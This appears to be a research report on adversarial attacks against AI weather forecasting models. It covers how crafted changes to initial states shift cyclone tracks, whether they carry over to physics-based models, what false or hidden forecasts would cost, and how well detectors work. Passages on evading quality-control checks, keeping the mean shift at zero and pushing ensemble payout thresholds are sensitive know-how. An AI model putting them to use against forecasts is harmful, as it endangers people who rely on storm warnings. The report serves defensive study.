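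The last term shows how *J* depends on the weather at the end of the forecast, and the transposed matrix traces that dependence back to the start. After a few days, the changes have usually grown too large for the linear version to be accurate. Backpropagation avoids this limit because it works on the full AI model.

The matrix also explains why a few changes matter far more than the rest. Suppose *M* makes one pattern of change ten times as large and shrinks 99 others to a tenth of their size. A random change of total size 1 puts about 0.1 into each pattern and still has a total size of about 1 at the end of the forecast. A change of size 1 made up entirely of the growing pattern grows to size 10.

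Meteorologists call the fastest-growing patterns singular vectors. Pu and colleagues note that ECMWF uses them to create the different starting states of its physics-based ensemble, so that the forecasts cover the errors most likely to matter. ECMWF has therefore long computed changes much like those an attacker would want.

From 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman and colleagues applied similar mathematics to weather control. Hoffman's idea, as *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* describes it, was that small, carefully designed changes could steer a chaotic atmosphere towards a desired outcome. The group computed small changes to the initial state that would steer simulated hurricanes in physics-based models. They adapted a form of data assimilation called 4D-Var, which normally searches for an initial state whose forecast fits recent observations. For weather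 control, the program fits the forecast to a goal instead. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\lambda\,C\big(f(X+\delta)\big)$$

where *C* measures how far the forecast is from the goal, such as a storm that stays offshore, and λ sets how much the goal counts against keeping the change small.

Someone attacking an AI forecast solves almost the same problem as Hoffman, but only has to change numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the false storm could ever form. Hoffman wanted to change real weather, so people would have had to heat or cool real air, and the model would have had to predict the effects correctly.

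Such calculations can also be misleading when they use physics-based models. In the late 1990s, researchers used adjoint models to find the changes to the initial state that would have most reduced the error of a two-day forecast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that in a later study, very different changes improved the forecast about equally, depending on how the researchers measured the error, and many made the first 12 hours worse. A change can therefore improve a physics-based model's forecast without making the initial state more realistic.

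### Tests with random noise

AI models cope well with random errors in some tests, which might reassure a forecaster. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added noise to every value in the model's input three and a half days before the end of the forecast. They ran the model 30 times at each noise level, from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation.

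With up to 10% noise, the forecast track stayed close to Florence's real path. From 20% noise upward, the track became steadily less accurate, though even at 50% the forecast storm still moved in roughly the right direction. FourCastNetv2 forecast too weak a storm at every noise level, including zero.

Noise with a nonzero mean made the forecasts nonsensical within a few steps. An attacker could not hide such noise, because even the smallest bias was 2% of each variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, that is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth.

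Some other AI models respond to noise quite differently. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added much stronger noise, equal to one standard deviation, to the input of several models. Microsoft's Aurora and SFNO, the design behind NVIDIA's FourCastNetv2, removed most of the noise and produced realistic weather. Aurora did so even when its input was an image of a cat. But Huawei's Pangu-Weather reduced the noise and then drifted into unrealistic weather, and the noise badly disturbed GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. The Florence result therefore comes from one of the models best at removing noise and can't be assumed to hold for the others.

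A model that resists one kind of noise may not resist another. Aurora's forecasts broke down when Lehmann and colleagues disturbed only its fixed maps of land, soil and terrain.

Calculated changes differ from random noise in two ways. Random noise puts very little into the patterns that grow, as in the example with 100 patterns. It also varies independently from one grid point to the next, so a network can easily smooth it out. The changes that Pu and colleagues calculated were broad areas of slightly warmer or cooler air and altered wind. The researchers removed everything smaller than about 200 km from the gradient, so smoothing would have little effect on what remained.

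Pu and colleagues also compared calculated changes with random changes of the same size. For all 12 typhoons, the calculated changes altered the five-day forecast around the storm more. Mixing random noise into the calculated changes, while keeping the total size fixed, reduced their effect. Errors taken from FuXi's own earlier forecasts, which resemble real background errors more than random noise does, also had less effect than the calculated changes.

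Measuring a model's resistance to random noise is useful because real instruments produce some noise. But the result is almost no help in predicting how the model would respond to an attacker who has access to its gradients.

### Whether AI gradients follow real physics

Storm Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Meteorologists later used a physics-based adjoint model to find which changes to the initial state would have most strengthened the storm's winds over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation with the gradients of the AI model SFNO and compared the results in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*

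The two models agreed closely on where the forecast was sensitive. Both showed sensitivity along a narrow band of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, with a matching band in temperature and an S-shaped pattern in the wind off the Portuguese coast. The AI model's patterns were coarser and generally had lower peaks.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then used these gradients to change SFNO's input. They scaled the changes to typical errors in an initial state, up to around 1 m/s for wind and 1 °C for temperature. Kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², enough to raise a 20 m/s wind to about 23 m/s. Reversing the changes weakened the storm by a similar amount. The same changes made 20 degrees farther west, where the model was not sensitive, hardly affected the forecast.

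An AI model's gradients can therefore identify weather features that matter in the real atmosphere. An attacker who used those gradients would be exploiting real physics, at least in part.

However, SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere that, as far as Baño-Medina and colleagues know, have no physical connection to the winds near the surface 36 hours later. It also depended more on the heights of pressure levels than on any other variable. The researchers saw the same dependence in similar experiments on two typhoons.

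AI models take these heights as separate inputs, so an attacker can falsify them without changing anything else. Physics-based models instead calculate them from other variables, such as temperature and pressure. Cyc-Attack raised some heights in GraphCast's input far above any in the comparison data. A physics-based model would have discarded those heights and calculated its own, which would probably have removed part of the attack.

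The Xynthia comparison is limited because it covers one storm outside the tropics, the two models started from different data, and Baño-Medina and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They also did not put the AI model's changes into the physics-based model.

Good forecasts do not guarantee realistic gradients either. Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the solution of Lorenz's three equations a short time ahead, and it was almost perfectly accurate. Because the equations are known, they could calculate exactly how the prediction should change with each input. The network's gradients could be furthest from the correct ones where its predictions were best. Training rewards a network for the right output, which it can produce even if it responds wrongly to changes in its input.

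### Corrections that help one AI model more than another

The mathematics of an attack can also improve a forecast. Vonich and Hakim took 732 past forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and searched for changes to GraphCast's input that would bring each forecast closer to what happened. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in an initial state. Nobody could do this for a live forecast, because the search requires data on the future weather.

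Vonich and Hakim tested the same changes to the initial state in Pangu-Weather. The changes reduced the error after four days by 62% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, and made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. If they had only corrected errors in the initial state, they should have helped other models almost as much as GraphCast. Most of the benefit was therefore either specific to GraphCast or lost when the changes were transferred to Pangu-Weather.

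Some loss was inevitable because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input states, does not use vertical wind and works on a finer grid. But an earlier study by Vonich and Hakim of a single heatwave, in North America in 2021, had found that the two models improved by similar amounts. The larger sample shows that one case can be misleading, so results from an attack demonstrated on a single storm may not generalize to others.

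Vonich and Hakim think it unlikely that their changes amount to an adversarial attack on GraphCast. They argue that attacks are meant to increase a model's error, while their method reduces it. This distinction is not convincing, because a targeted attack also reduces an error, the difference between the forecast and the one the attacker wants. In both cases the program searches for an input that leads to a chosen output.

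Their stronger argument is that the changes, averaged over the year, formed a coherent pattern that strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Independent measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. The changes therefore seem partly to correct a real error in ERA5 and partly to compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

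In their November 2026 paper, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate weakness in the model from weakness in the atmosphere. Each round of the search proposed a change to the initial state and a small adjustment to GraphCast's weights. The program kept the change to the initial state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Otherwise it could adjust only the weights. The average reductions in error in the two models differed by 64% without this filter and by 10% with it.

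An attacker could use the same filter to look for false data that work on several models at once. The filter requires running the second model but not computing its gradients, so the attacker would not need that model's weights if it were available as a service. The gap in the original results suggests that an attack designed for one AI model will often be much less effective on another, although an attacker might be able to use the filter to recover some of the lost effect.

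### Changes that carry over to a physics-based model

Pu and colleagues' study of FuXi comes closest to directly testing whether such changes exploit a weakness in the atmosphere or in the network. They repeated the altered forecasts for all 12 typhoons in WRF, a physics-based model, on a 15 km grid. None of the storms were in FuXi's training data.

The calculated changes altered WRF's forecast around Chanthu slightly less than FuXi's, but more than any of the other changes tested in WRF. They also had the largest overall effect in WRF across the 12 typhoons.

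The changes to Chanthu's surroundings make physical sense, and a forecaster would recognise them all as reasons for a typhoon to take a more westerly path. A patch of warmer air about 800 km northwest of the storm lowered the pressure there and drew the storm west. Other changes strengthened an area of high pressure to the north and weakened a distant trough over western China, both of which made it harder for Chanthu to turn north.

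However, Pu and colleagues were looking for realistic error growth, and their choices made them more likely to find it. Filtering out small-scale changes removed much of the detail that a network might respond to and a physics-based model would not. They also left moisture and surface conditions unchanged because AI models represent these less reliably. An attacker would have no reason to follow these restrictions unless they wanted the attack to work on physics-based models too.

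Hakim and Agrawal's work on Hurricane Fiona offers weaker support for the same conclusion. NeuralGCM is only partly a neural network, so real dynamics contributed to Fiona's turn towards the mid-Atlantic coast, but Hakim and Agrawal leave tests in a high-resolution physics-based model to future research. Without their penalty on sudden changes in the first hour, unrealistic noise built up in the initial state, so a search for an extreme storm has to be constrained to stay within plausible weather.

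Other researchers have used this kind of search for heatwaves. Hakim and Agrawal cite a study of the 2021 North American heatwave in which the search produced a heatwave 3.7 °C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ensemble forecasts. Even an ensemble that large can miss outcomes that a calculated change produces, so a forecast outside the ensemble's range does not necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

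### Changes that exploit the network

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* gives the clearest evidence that an attack can depend on unrealistic behaviour. The researchers, at Chiba University, want to find out whether small interventions could weaken real downpours. Using GenCast, they tested their own method and Imgrund and colleagues' attack on 219 extreme rain events from 2022. Both methods changed only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the end of the forecast.

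The attack alters the weather grid directly. The Chiba method instead steers GenCast towards less rain while the model removes noise, then uses the resulting weather state. This keeps the altered state closer to the real weather GenCast was trained on.

The attack cut the forecast rain by 95%, while the Chiba method cut it by 31% to 85%, depending on the method's strength. But the attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, and these local downpours depend mainly on conditions lower down. In India and Mozambique, the attack removed nearly all the rain from the forecast without increasing it anywhere nearby. The Chiba method increased the forecast rain in neighbouring areas, as one would expect if the moisture was still in the air. Even at its strongest setting, it disturbed the forecast for the rest of the world only about a fifth as much as the attack did.

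These results suggest that the attack exploited GenCast's faults, though it was not entirely specific to GenCast. When the researchers added the same changes to GraphCast's input, it also forecast less rain in the examples from India and Brazil, but the decrease was not large enough in the one from Japan. The Chiba method worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan. Three examples are too few to compare the methods reliably. GenCast and GraphCast both come from Google DeepMind and learned from ERA5, so they may share some faults.

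A physics-based model would be a stricter test because wind, pressure and temperature have to fit together in it. Around a mature cyclone, for example, they come close to gradient wind balance:

$$\frac{V^2}{r}+fV=\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{dp}{dr}$$

Here *V* is the wind speed at distance *r* from the centre, *f* is the effect of the Earth's rotation, ρ is the density of the air, and *dp/dr* is the rate at which pressure rises outwards. At 40 km from the centre of a hurricane in the subtropics, a wind of 50 m/s requires the pressure to rise by about 0.7 hPa per kilometre. If someone strengthened the wind in the initial state but left the pressure unchanged, a physics-based model would adjust both, and much of the change could disappear within hours.

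AI models do not enforce gradient wind balance. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes tests in which AI-generated storms looked convincing but departed from this balance, especially near the centre. An AI model might therefore carry forward a false wind field that a physics-based model would quickly correct.

### A new weakness or an old one made cheaper

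None of the attack papers reports running its altered input through a physics-based model. The Chiba researchers suggest doing so but explain why it is difficult. The two kinds of model use different variables and grids, so the input has to be converted, and a change might fade in the physics-based model because the conversion upset its balance. A fair test would also need random changes of the same size, which Pu and colleagues included in theirs.

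Until someone runs that test, the best way to judge where the weakness lies is to consider whether the atmosphere could produce the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues' attack on temperature almost certainly depends on a fault in GenCast. At its strongest, it raised forecasts by an average of nearly 25 °C across the cities, including some in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from day to day. A tiny change can alter where warm air goes, but most of the cities have no air nearby hot enough to cause such a rise. A physics-based model given the same input would be very unlikely to predict it.

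Redirecting a cyclone is different, because real cyclones sometimes take very different paths after small changes in the surrounding winds. Hoffman's simulations and the experiments on Chanthu both found this sensitivity in physics-based models. An attack that moves a forecast storm by shifting a trough could therefore produce a wrong track in every model that starts from the false data. Cyc-Attack is harder to classify. Its altered heights look unphysical, but it also changed other variables, and the published results do not show which of them moved the forecast storms.

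If attacks on storm tracks exploit real atmospheric dynamics, AI mainly makes them easier to compute. Earlier calculations of the most damaging changes to cyclone forecasts usually covered less than 48 hours, while Pu and colleagues covered five days. Baño-Medina and colleagues computed their gradients within minutes on a single ordinary processor, using a model that anyone can download. In the Chiba study, Imgrund and colleagues' attack took about 14 seconds per event.

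Mahendran and colleagues thought that attacking physics-based forecasts was unfeasible because of the time and expense, but the experiments with WRF suggest a shortcut. An attacker could calculate the changes on a public AI model and use them against a physics-based one, without building an adjoint model. An agency that stopped using AI models would therefore still be vulnerable, although the attacker would have to get the false data into the initial state.

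## What a false or hidden cyclone forecast would cost

Nobody has reported harm from a manipulated cyclone forecast, so any estimate of that harm has to rely on comparisons. The closest are unintentional forecast errors and past evacuations. These give a rough idea of the harm from one wrong forecast, but they may understate the harm from a manipulated one, because an attacker could choose which storm and coast to target.

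### How a false forecast changes a decision

The standard way to estimate what a forecast is worth is the cost-loss model. Suppose that protecting a building costs 1 unit, that a hit on an unprotected building costs 10, and that protection prevents the whole loss. If *p* is the probability of a hit, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10*p*, and a sensible owner chooses the cheaper option:

$$\text{expected cost} = \min(1,\; 10p)$$

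The two options cost the same when *p* is 10%, so the owner protects the building whenever the risk is higher than that.

Suppose protection costs an owner 1 unit and an unprotected hit costs 10. If the true risk is 40%, the owner should buy protection. An attacker who hides the storm persuades the owner to do nothing, which raises the expected cost from 1 to 4. If the true risk is 2%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2, but an attacker who fakes a high risk persuades the owner to spend 1 on protection. Hiding the storm therefore adds 3 units, and faking one adds 0.8. Faking a storm can never add more than 1 unit to this owner's expected cost, while hiding a certain hit would add 9. An attacker who moves a forecast storm from one coast to another hides the real risk on the first coast and fakes a risk on the second.

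In this model, the manipulation causes no loss unless it moves the apparent risk across the owner's threshold. If an attacker lowered the apparent risk from 40% to 15%, the owner would still protect the building. A hospital might have a threshold of 30%, because moving patients is expensive and dangerous, and the same false forecast would lead it not to move them.

The example is simplified. Evacuation does not save everyone, and it kills some people who would have been safe at home. It costs more when millions of people leave at once, and it takes time, so a correct decision to evacuate can come too late. The example also measures lives and property on the same scale.

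In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) extend the model to let people choose how much protection to buy. They assume that people know how large forecast errors usually are and notice when this changes. An attack would break that assumption, because a city that had prepared for an error of the usual size could unknowingly face a much larger one. This is another reason the record of unintentional errors may understate the harm.

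### How the achieved shifts compare with ordinary errors

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* tested an attack on Hurricane Zeta that reached false paths averaging about 180 and 240 km from the original. The table compares these distances with the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) track errors in the Atlantic, which Cangialosi and colleagues report in nautical miles and are converted here to kilometers. The last column gives the radius of the forecast cone, the NHC's published zone of uncertainty around the track.

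| Hours ahead | Average error, 2020–2024 | Average error, 2025 | Cone radius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64 km | 60 km | 72 km |
| 36 | 85 km | 80 km | 91 km |
| 48 | 109 km | 99 km | 115 km |
| 72 | 166 km | 158 km | 176 km |
| 96 | 238 km | 205 km | 248 km |
| 120 | 343 km | 300 km | 370 km |

A shift of 180 km is slightly larger than an average three-day error, and 240 km is about the average four-day error for 2020–2024, so errors of that size would not be remarkable so far ahead. But 240 km is more than twice the average error at 48 hours and nearly three times at 36 hours. The same shift does much more harm if it lasts until officials have to decide whom to evacuate.

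The comparison is approximate. The experiment averaged the distance along a whole path that began at the storm's real position, so the shift would have been smaller in the first days and larger later. It also covered only one storm, and an unaltered forecast might have passed the test for the 180 km path.

A falsified shift would also be added to the ordinary forecast error. If a 180 km shift and an ordinary error of 166 km were at right angles, the storm would end up about 245 km from its forecast position. If they were in the same direction, it would end up 346 km away.

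The cone gives some protection against both kinds of error. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, it encloses a series of circles along the forecast track, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official errors from the past five years. Even without tampering, a storm's centre therefore falls outside the circle about a third of the time. People who prepare throughout the cone would also be ready if someone shifted the forecast track by a moderate distance.

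The NHC draws the cone around the forecast track, so a false track would also move the cone. The cone's width depends on past errors, so it shrinks as forecasts improve, and it does not increase when the models disagree about the current storm. Between 1995 and 2004, the average three-day error was 374 km, so a 240 km shift would have been smaller than a typical error. The safety margin is now narrower, which is good for everyone as long as nobody has falsified the forecast.

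The National Weather Service has an experimental cone for 2026 that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time at each forecast hour. A wider cone would cover larger falsified shifts in the forecast track, but it would also lead more people to prepare for storms that miss them.

The experiments changed one model's forecast, but the official track draws on several. In 2025, the US physics-based model, the GFS, had an average five-day error of 671 km in the Atlantic, compared with 312 km for the official forecast in the same cases. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that this was the GFS's worst result at five days in 20 years. Official errors usually rise and fall with those of the GFS, but that year they stayed below the five-year average, so forecasters can evidently disregard one bad model, even an important one.

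Forecasters have a harder time when all the models go wrong together, as happened with Hurricane Rita in September 2005. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006) describes how the reliable models shifted their tracks south almost in unison, then back north two days later, and the official forecast followed both times. The National Hurricane Center made both changes cautiously, which kept its errors beyond 36 hours smaller than those of the consensus aids. A falsified initial state shared by several AI models could shift their tracks together in a similar way.

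### The cost of evacuating for nothing

Rita also shows how dangerous an evacuation can be. More than two million people may have left their homes in Texas, about two-thirds of them without an evacuation order. Hurricane Katrina had devastated New Orleans less than a month earlier, and people were afraid of a repeat. Many spent 12 to 36 hours on jammed roads in temperatures of up to 38 °C, short of water and fuel. Rita then came ashore near the Louisiana border, well east of Houston.

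The storm's wind, water and tornadoes killed seven people. Knabb and colleagues count at least 55 more deaths in Texas that the storm caused indirectly. More than 20 of these people died in an accident on a bus carrying mostly elderly evacuees from a nursing home. Others died of heat exhaustion on the road, and six died of carbon monoxide poisoning in Beaumont. In one entry of its storm records, the National Weather Service lists at least 34 indirect deaths, most of them during the evacuation.

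Other counts are higher. US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas*, a compilation of published figures, cites counts of 90 evacuation deaths in a 2006 medical paper and 107 in the Houston Chronicle. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* estimates 309 more deaths than expected (plausible range 182 to 429) in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, after storms in 2005. This estimate does not separate evacuation deaths from others. The county's winds stayed below hurricane force, so the estimate may mean that the lists of named victims missed some deaths.

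Hurricane Rita was real and dangerous, and the errors in its official track forecasts were well below the average of the previous ten years. A fabricated hurricane forecast could cause similar deaths, because a bus fire or heat exhaustion on a blocked motorway can kill people whether or not the storm arrives. Rita is close to a worst case, because the memory of Katrina, the heat and the lack of a plan for so many cars all made the evacuation deadlier.

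The risk is greatest for people in poor health. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, a study of evacuations after the Fukushima nuclear accident, cites research on long-stay residents of care facilities in four US hurricanes. Evacuation raised their chance of dying within 90 days by at least two and a half percentage points. If a false forecast led to the evacuation of 1,000 such residents, about 25 or more additional deaths would result.

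The financial costs are easier to estimate. Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that reached the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties forecast to get hurricane-force winds each received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties forecast to get weaker winds. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, Miami-Dade County was granted over $13 million, which paid for more than 9,500 hours of police overtime, among other things. If the average held, a fabricated hurricane that threatened ten counties could divert some $360 million. That figure excludes spending by households and businesses. Molina and Rudik cite research estimating that evacuation alone costs tens of millions of dollars for some hurricanes.

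Forecasts that no one has tampered with also lead to spending in the wrong places. About 18% of the federal protection money went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 m/s, too weak to do much damage. The government already accepts this cost in order to be cautious, and an attacker would add to it.

Surveys after hurricanes have generally found little sign that people who evacuate unnecessarily stay home the next time, although officials often worry that they will. Research on US tornadoes, however, has found more deaths in places where false warnings are common. The difference may arise because tornado warnings are much more frequent, so people have more chances to learn to ignore them. One fabricated hurricane forecast would probably have little effect on later evacuations, as long as people believed it was an honest mistake.

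### How late a correction can come

The NHC updates its forecast every six hours, so it has many chances to correct a false one, but a correction helps only if people still have time to act on it. Texas officials began ordering evacuations for Rita on 21 September, before the NHC issued its hurricane watch that afternoon, 58 hours ahead of landfall. When the models shifted back north early the next day, the evacuation of Galveston was already under way. The new track also increased the danger to Beaumont, Port Arthur and southwestern Louisiana, so officials there ordered a second evacuation, telling people to leave at once.

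If a forecast hides a storm, the deadline for correcting it depends on how long the threatened area takes to evacuate. Suppose a city needs 30 hours to evacuate, and officials need 6 hours to decide and spread the word. The forecast must then be right at least 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. The NHC aims to issue its warnings 36 hours ahead, so the city would have no time to spare. Before Rita, some people took 36 hours to drive out, and a correction 36 hours ahead would come too late for them. A small town that can evacuate in 10 hours would need the correction only 16 hours ahead, if its officials also need 6 hours.

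An attacker would therefore have to falsify several updates in a row. An attack that ran from 72 to 36 hours before the winds reached a large city would have to falsify six. Satellite images would show the hurricane throughout, so the attacker could hide its future path but not its existence. People on nearby coasts would know about it, and some would prepare regardless of the official track.

Correcting a fabricated cyclone forecast early can prevent much of the harm. Once people are on the road, though, they have already bought fuel and lost wages, and patients have already been through the most dangerous part of the move.

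### The cost of an unexpected hit

Molina and Rudik also give the best estimate of what it costs to be unprepared. They compared counties with similar actual wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast had underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 m/s, damage was $47 million higher per county than with an accurate forecast. Where it was 8 to 10 m/s too low, damage was about $220 million higher, and federal spending on recovery rose by another $20 million. The extra damage equaled about 15% of the county's yearly economic output, or over $5,500 per person.

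These are errors in wind speed, but a false track would cause them too, because the wind in a county depends heavily on how close the storm passes. The extra damage and recovery spending come to about $240 million per county, more than six times the additional federal money for protection in a county with a hurricane forecast. The real gap is smaller because the comparison leaves out private spending on protection. The comparison still supports the conclusion from the cost-loss example that hiding a storm does more harm than inventing one.

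A hidden hurricane could cause larger errors than those in the study. If a county expected winds of 15 m/s and got 40 m/s, the error would be 25 m/s. Underestimates of even 8 to 10 m/s occurred in only 1.7% of the study's cases, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of such a large error. In the study, damage rose faster than the error, but this cannot continue indefinitely, because a worse forecast makes no further difference once nobody has prepared.

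Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in forecasts since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The saving per storm is more than the United States spent on all federal weather forecasting in 2015. An attack that made one forecast as poor as those of 2007 could cost a similar amount, and an attack that hid a storm completely could cost more.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows how much people can lose if a good forecast goes wrong. ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025) reports that the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) track forecast four days before landfall was only about 21 km off. The NHC also gave almost three days' notice that a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, would hit the island. Jamaica is roughly 235 km long, so a westward shift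 of 240 km would have moved the forecast track off the island.

Hurricane Otis in October 2023 is a closer parallel to a hidden storm, although the forecast error was in its strength, not its track. About a day and a half before landfall, forecasters still expected it to reach the Mexican coast as a tropical storm. It hit Acapulco as a Category 5 hurricane and killed about 50 people. Nobody can tell how many of them a better forecast would have saved.

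Even an accurate warning does not save everyone. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* found that about half of the people who drowned in the 2012 storm were in flooded homes in areas already under mandatory evacuation orders. But drowning in storm surges was by far the most common cause of hurricane deaths before the 1970s, and the paper attributes the drop in drownings since then partly to better warnings and evacuations. A hidden forecast would therefore be most dangerous on low-lying coasts, where leaving in time makes the most difference.

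### Aid, insurance and energy

Some decisions follow a forecast almost automatically. Humanitarian organisations, including the Red Cross, have schemes that release money before a cyclone arrives if the forecast passes an agreed threshold. Families can then buy food or secure their homes in time, but the threshold also gives an attacker a precise target. Suppose a scheme pays out when at least 25 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble predict destructive winds in a district. If 23 do, an attacker could release the money by changing only two forecasts, and if 26 do, changing two would block it.

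A false payout would reach people who could use the money, though the fund might run short before the next real storm. A blocked payout could do more harm, because families would go without help when they needed it. In the United States, officials have more chance to question a forecast before they spend money. Molina and Rudik describe a Hurricane Liaison Team that connects federal and local officials with NHC meteorologists.

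Insurers commonly stop selling new policies in an area once it is under a hurricane watch or warning. A false watch would delay house purchases that require insurance, at a modest cost. If a storm were hidden, insurers would keep selling policies, and anyone who knew the true forecast could buy cover just before the damage. Parametric insurance usually pays according to measured weather, so a false forecast alone would not trigger a payout.

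Investors may also react before a storm arrives. Catastrophe bonds lose some or all of their value if a severe enough disaster occurs, so their prices can fall when a forecast track approaches a large city. However, markets do not respond to every forecast. Molina and Rudik cite research that found no sign that seasonal hurricane forecasts, which come out once a year, affected option prices.

Oil and gas companies must act on forecasts early to get workers off their platforms in time. AccuWeather's *Ten Years Since Rita* reports that nearly all production in the Gulf stopped as workers evacuated before Hurricane Rita. The storm destroyed 66 platforms, so the evacuation probably saved many lives. A false hurricane forecast could cause the same shutdown unnecessarily, and a forecast that hid a real hurricane could leave crews in its path.

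*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* describes a scenario in which an attacker falsifies a forecast to show a hurricane heading towards oil refineries, in order to move energy prices. The false forecast could also leave the US East Coast unprepared for the real storm. Prices might recover soon after forecasters corrected the track, but the refineries would already have lost production, and people on the East Coast would have lost time to prepare.

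### The loss of public trust

If people learned that someone had manipulated a forecast, they would wonder which other forecasts were false, so the harm could continue long after forecasters had corrected the forecast. An honest false alarm doesn't necessarily make people doubt a weather service's motives or competence.

Suppose that the owner in the cost-loss example distrusts forecasters and halves every risk they announce. When the true risk is 15%, the owner treats it as 7.5% and does nothing, so the expected cost is 1.5 instead of 1. The owner makes the same mistake whenever the true risk is between 10% and 20%, even if all the later forecasts are accurate. Lost trust can therefore affect decisions about many storms, not only the one whose forecast was manipulated.

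Nobody has measured how much trust an agency would lose over a manipulated weather forecast, because no such manipulation is known. The loss would probably depend on how the agency behaved. NOAA reportedly kept quiet about the 2014 intrusion until a newspaper revealed it. An agency that concealed a falsified hurricane forecast in this way could lose more trust for hiding the attack than for the attack itself.

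Announcing a manipulation quickly can also do harm. If the agency did not yet know which forecasts were affected, an announcement during a hurricane could lead people to ignore a correct warning. A convincing false claim of tampering might cause the same confusion, even if the person making it had no access to weather data.

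## Tests of ways to detect or withstand manipulation

Researchers have tested two detectors against attacks on global AI weather models. One missed at least about 97% of the attacks. The other caught up to 80%, but only after its designers had given it examples of the attack. Most other defences are proposals or come from fields such as image recognition, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on a global weather model. A forecasting agency would add any of these defences to the checks it already runs on every observation.

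### Quality control of observations

Forecasting centres use hand-written rules to reject faulty readings before data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues describe two main kinds. Some rules check whether a reading is consistent with earlier readings and nearby ones. Others check whether it is close enough to the best available estimate, such as a recent short-range forecast.

The allowed difference between a reading and the forecast depends on the expected errors in both. Suppose a buoy has a typical error of 1 hPa and the short forecast has one of 2 hPa. A genuine reading will typically differ from the forecast by √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 hPa. If the centre allows four times that amount, the limit is about 9 hPa. With a forecast of 1,004 hPa, the centre would reject a false reading of 990 hPa but accept one of 996 hPa, even if the true pressure is 1,000 hPa.

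These rules work well against crude tampering at one station. A comparison with neighbouring stations would probably have flagged the 5 °C jump at a single Paris station in April 2026.

Small, coordinated changes are much harder to catch this way. If an attacker lowers 100 pressure readings by 1.1 hPa each, every reading stays well within the 9 hPa limit, and neighbouring readings still agree because they have all shifted by the same amount. A centre could catch this by averaging the differences across all 100 readings. The average of 100 independent differences normally varies by only about 0.2 hPa, so a shift of 1.1 hPa would stand out. But an attacker who raises some readings and lowers others can keep the average change at zero, as in the attack on GenCast.

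An attacker who edits the finished initial state avoids these rules, because the centre applies them to observations. Mahendran and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the AI model's input data. They suggest looking for outliers, missing values and changes in the distribution of values, and checking whether the state is physically plausible given the previous one. They accept that some attacks could pass all these checks, but argue that the checks would still limit what an attacker can do.

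Checking whether variables are consistent with each other looks especially promising. When Arif and colleagues changed only the temperature near the ground, they altered fewer values but may have broken the usual relationship between temperature and the other variables. Cyc-Attack produced upper-air heights that did not fit plausible temperatures. Neither study tested whether a centre's own consistency checks would have caught the altered data.

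### A test that measures the amount of noise

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect their attack from the extra noise in the initial state. They gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise never changes and that the defender knows it exactly. The defender then uses a chi-square test, which compares the measured variance of the errors with the normal one:

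$$T=\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of values, *s*² is the measured variance and σ_b² is the normal variance. The defender raises an alarm if *T* is higher than chance would plausibly produce. A real centre could not calculate *s*² exactly, because that requires knowing the true state of the atmosphere.

For each attack, the researchers used the smallest amount of noise that would make GenCast forecast extreme weather. They let the two older attacks exceed the usual limit of 0.25% if necessary.

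| Attack | Detected, wind | Detected, temperature | Detected, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for image generators | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| Designed for robot controllers | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. The result supports only a narrower conclusion, partly because detection depends on how many false alarms the defender accepts. They do not state the false-alarm rate they chose, but it must have been very low. Added noise makes an alarm more likely, so the test must flag clean data less often than attacked data. It flagged only 0.20% of the rain attacks, so its false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%, or three false alarms a year for a centre that produces four initial states a day.

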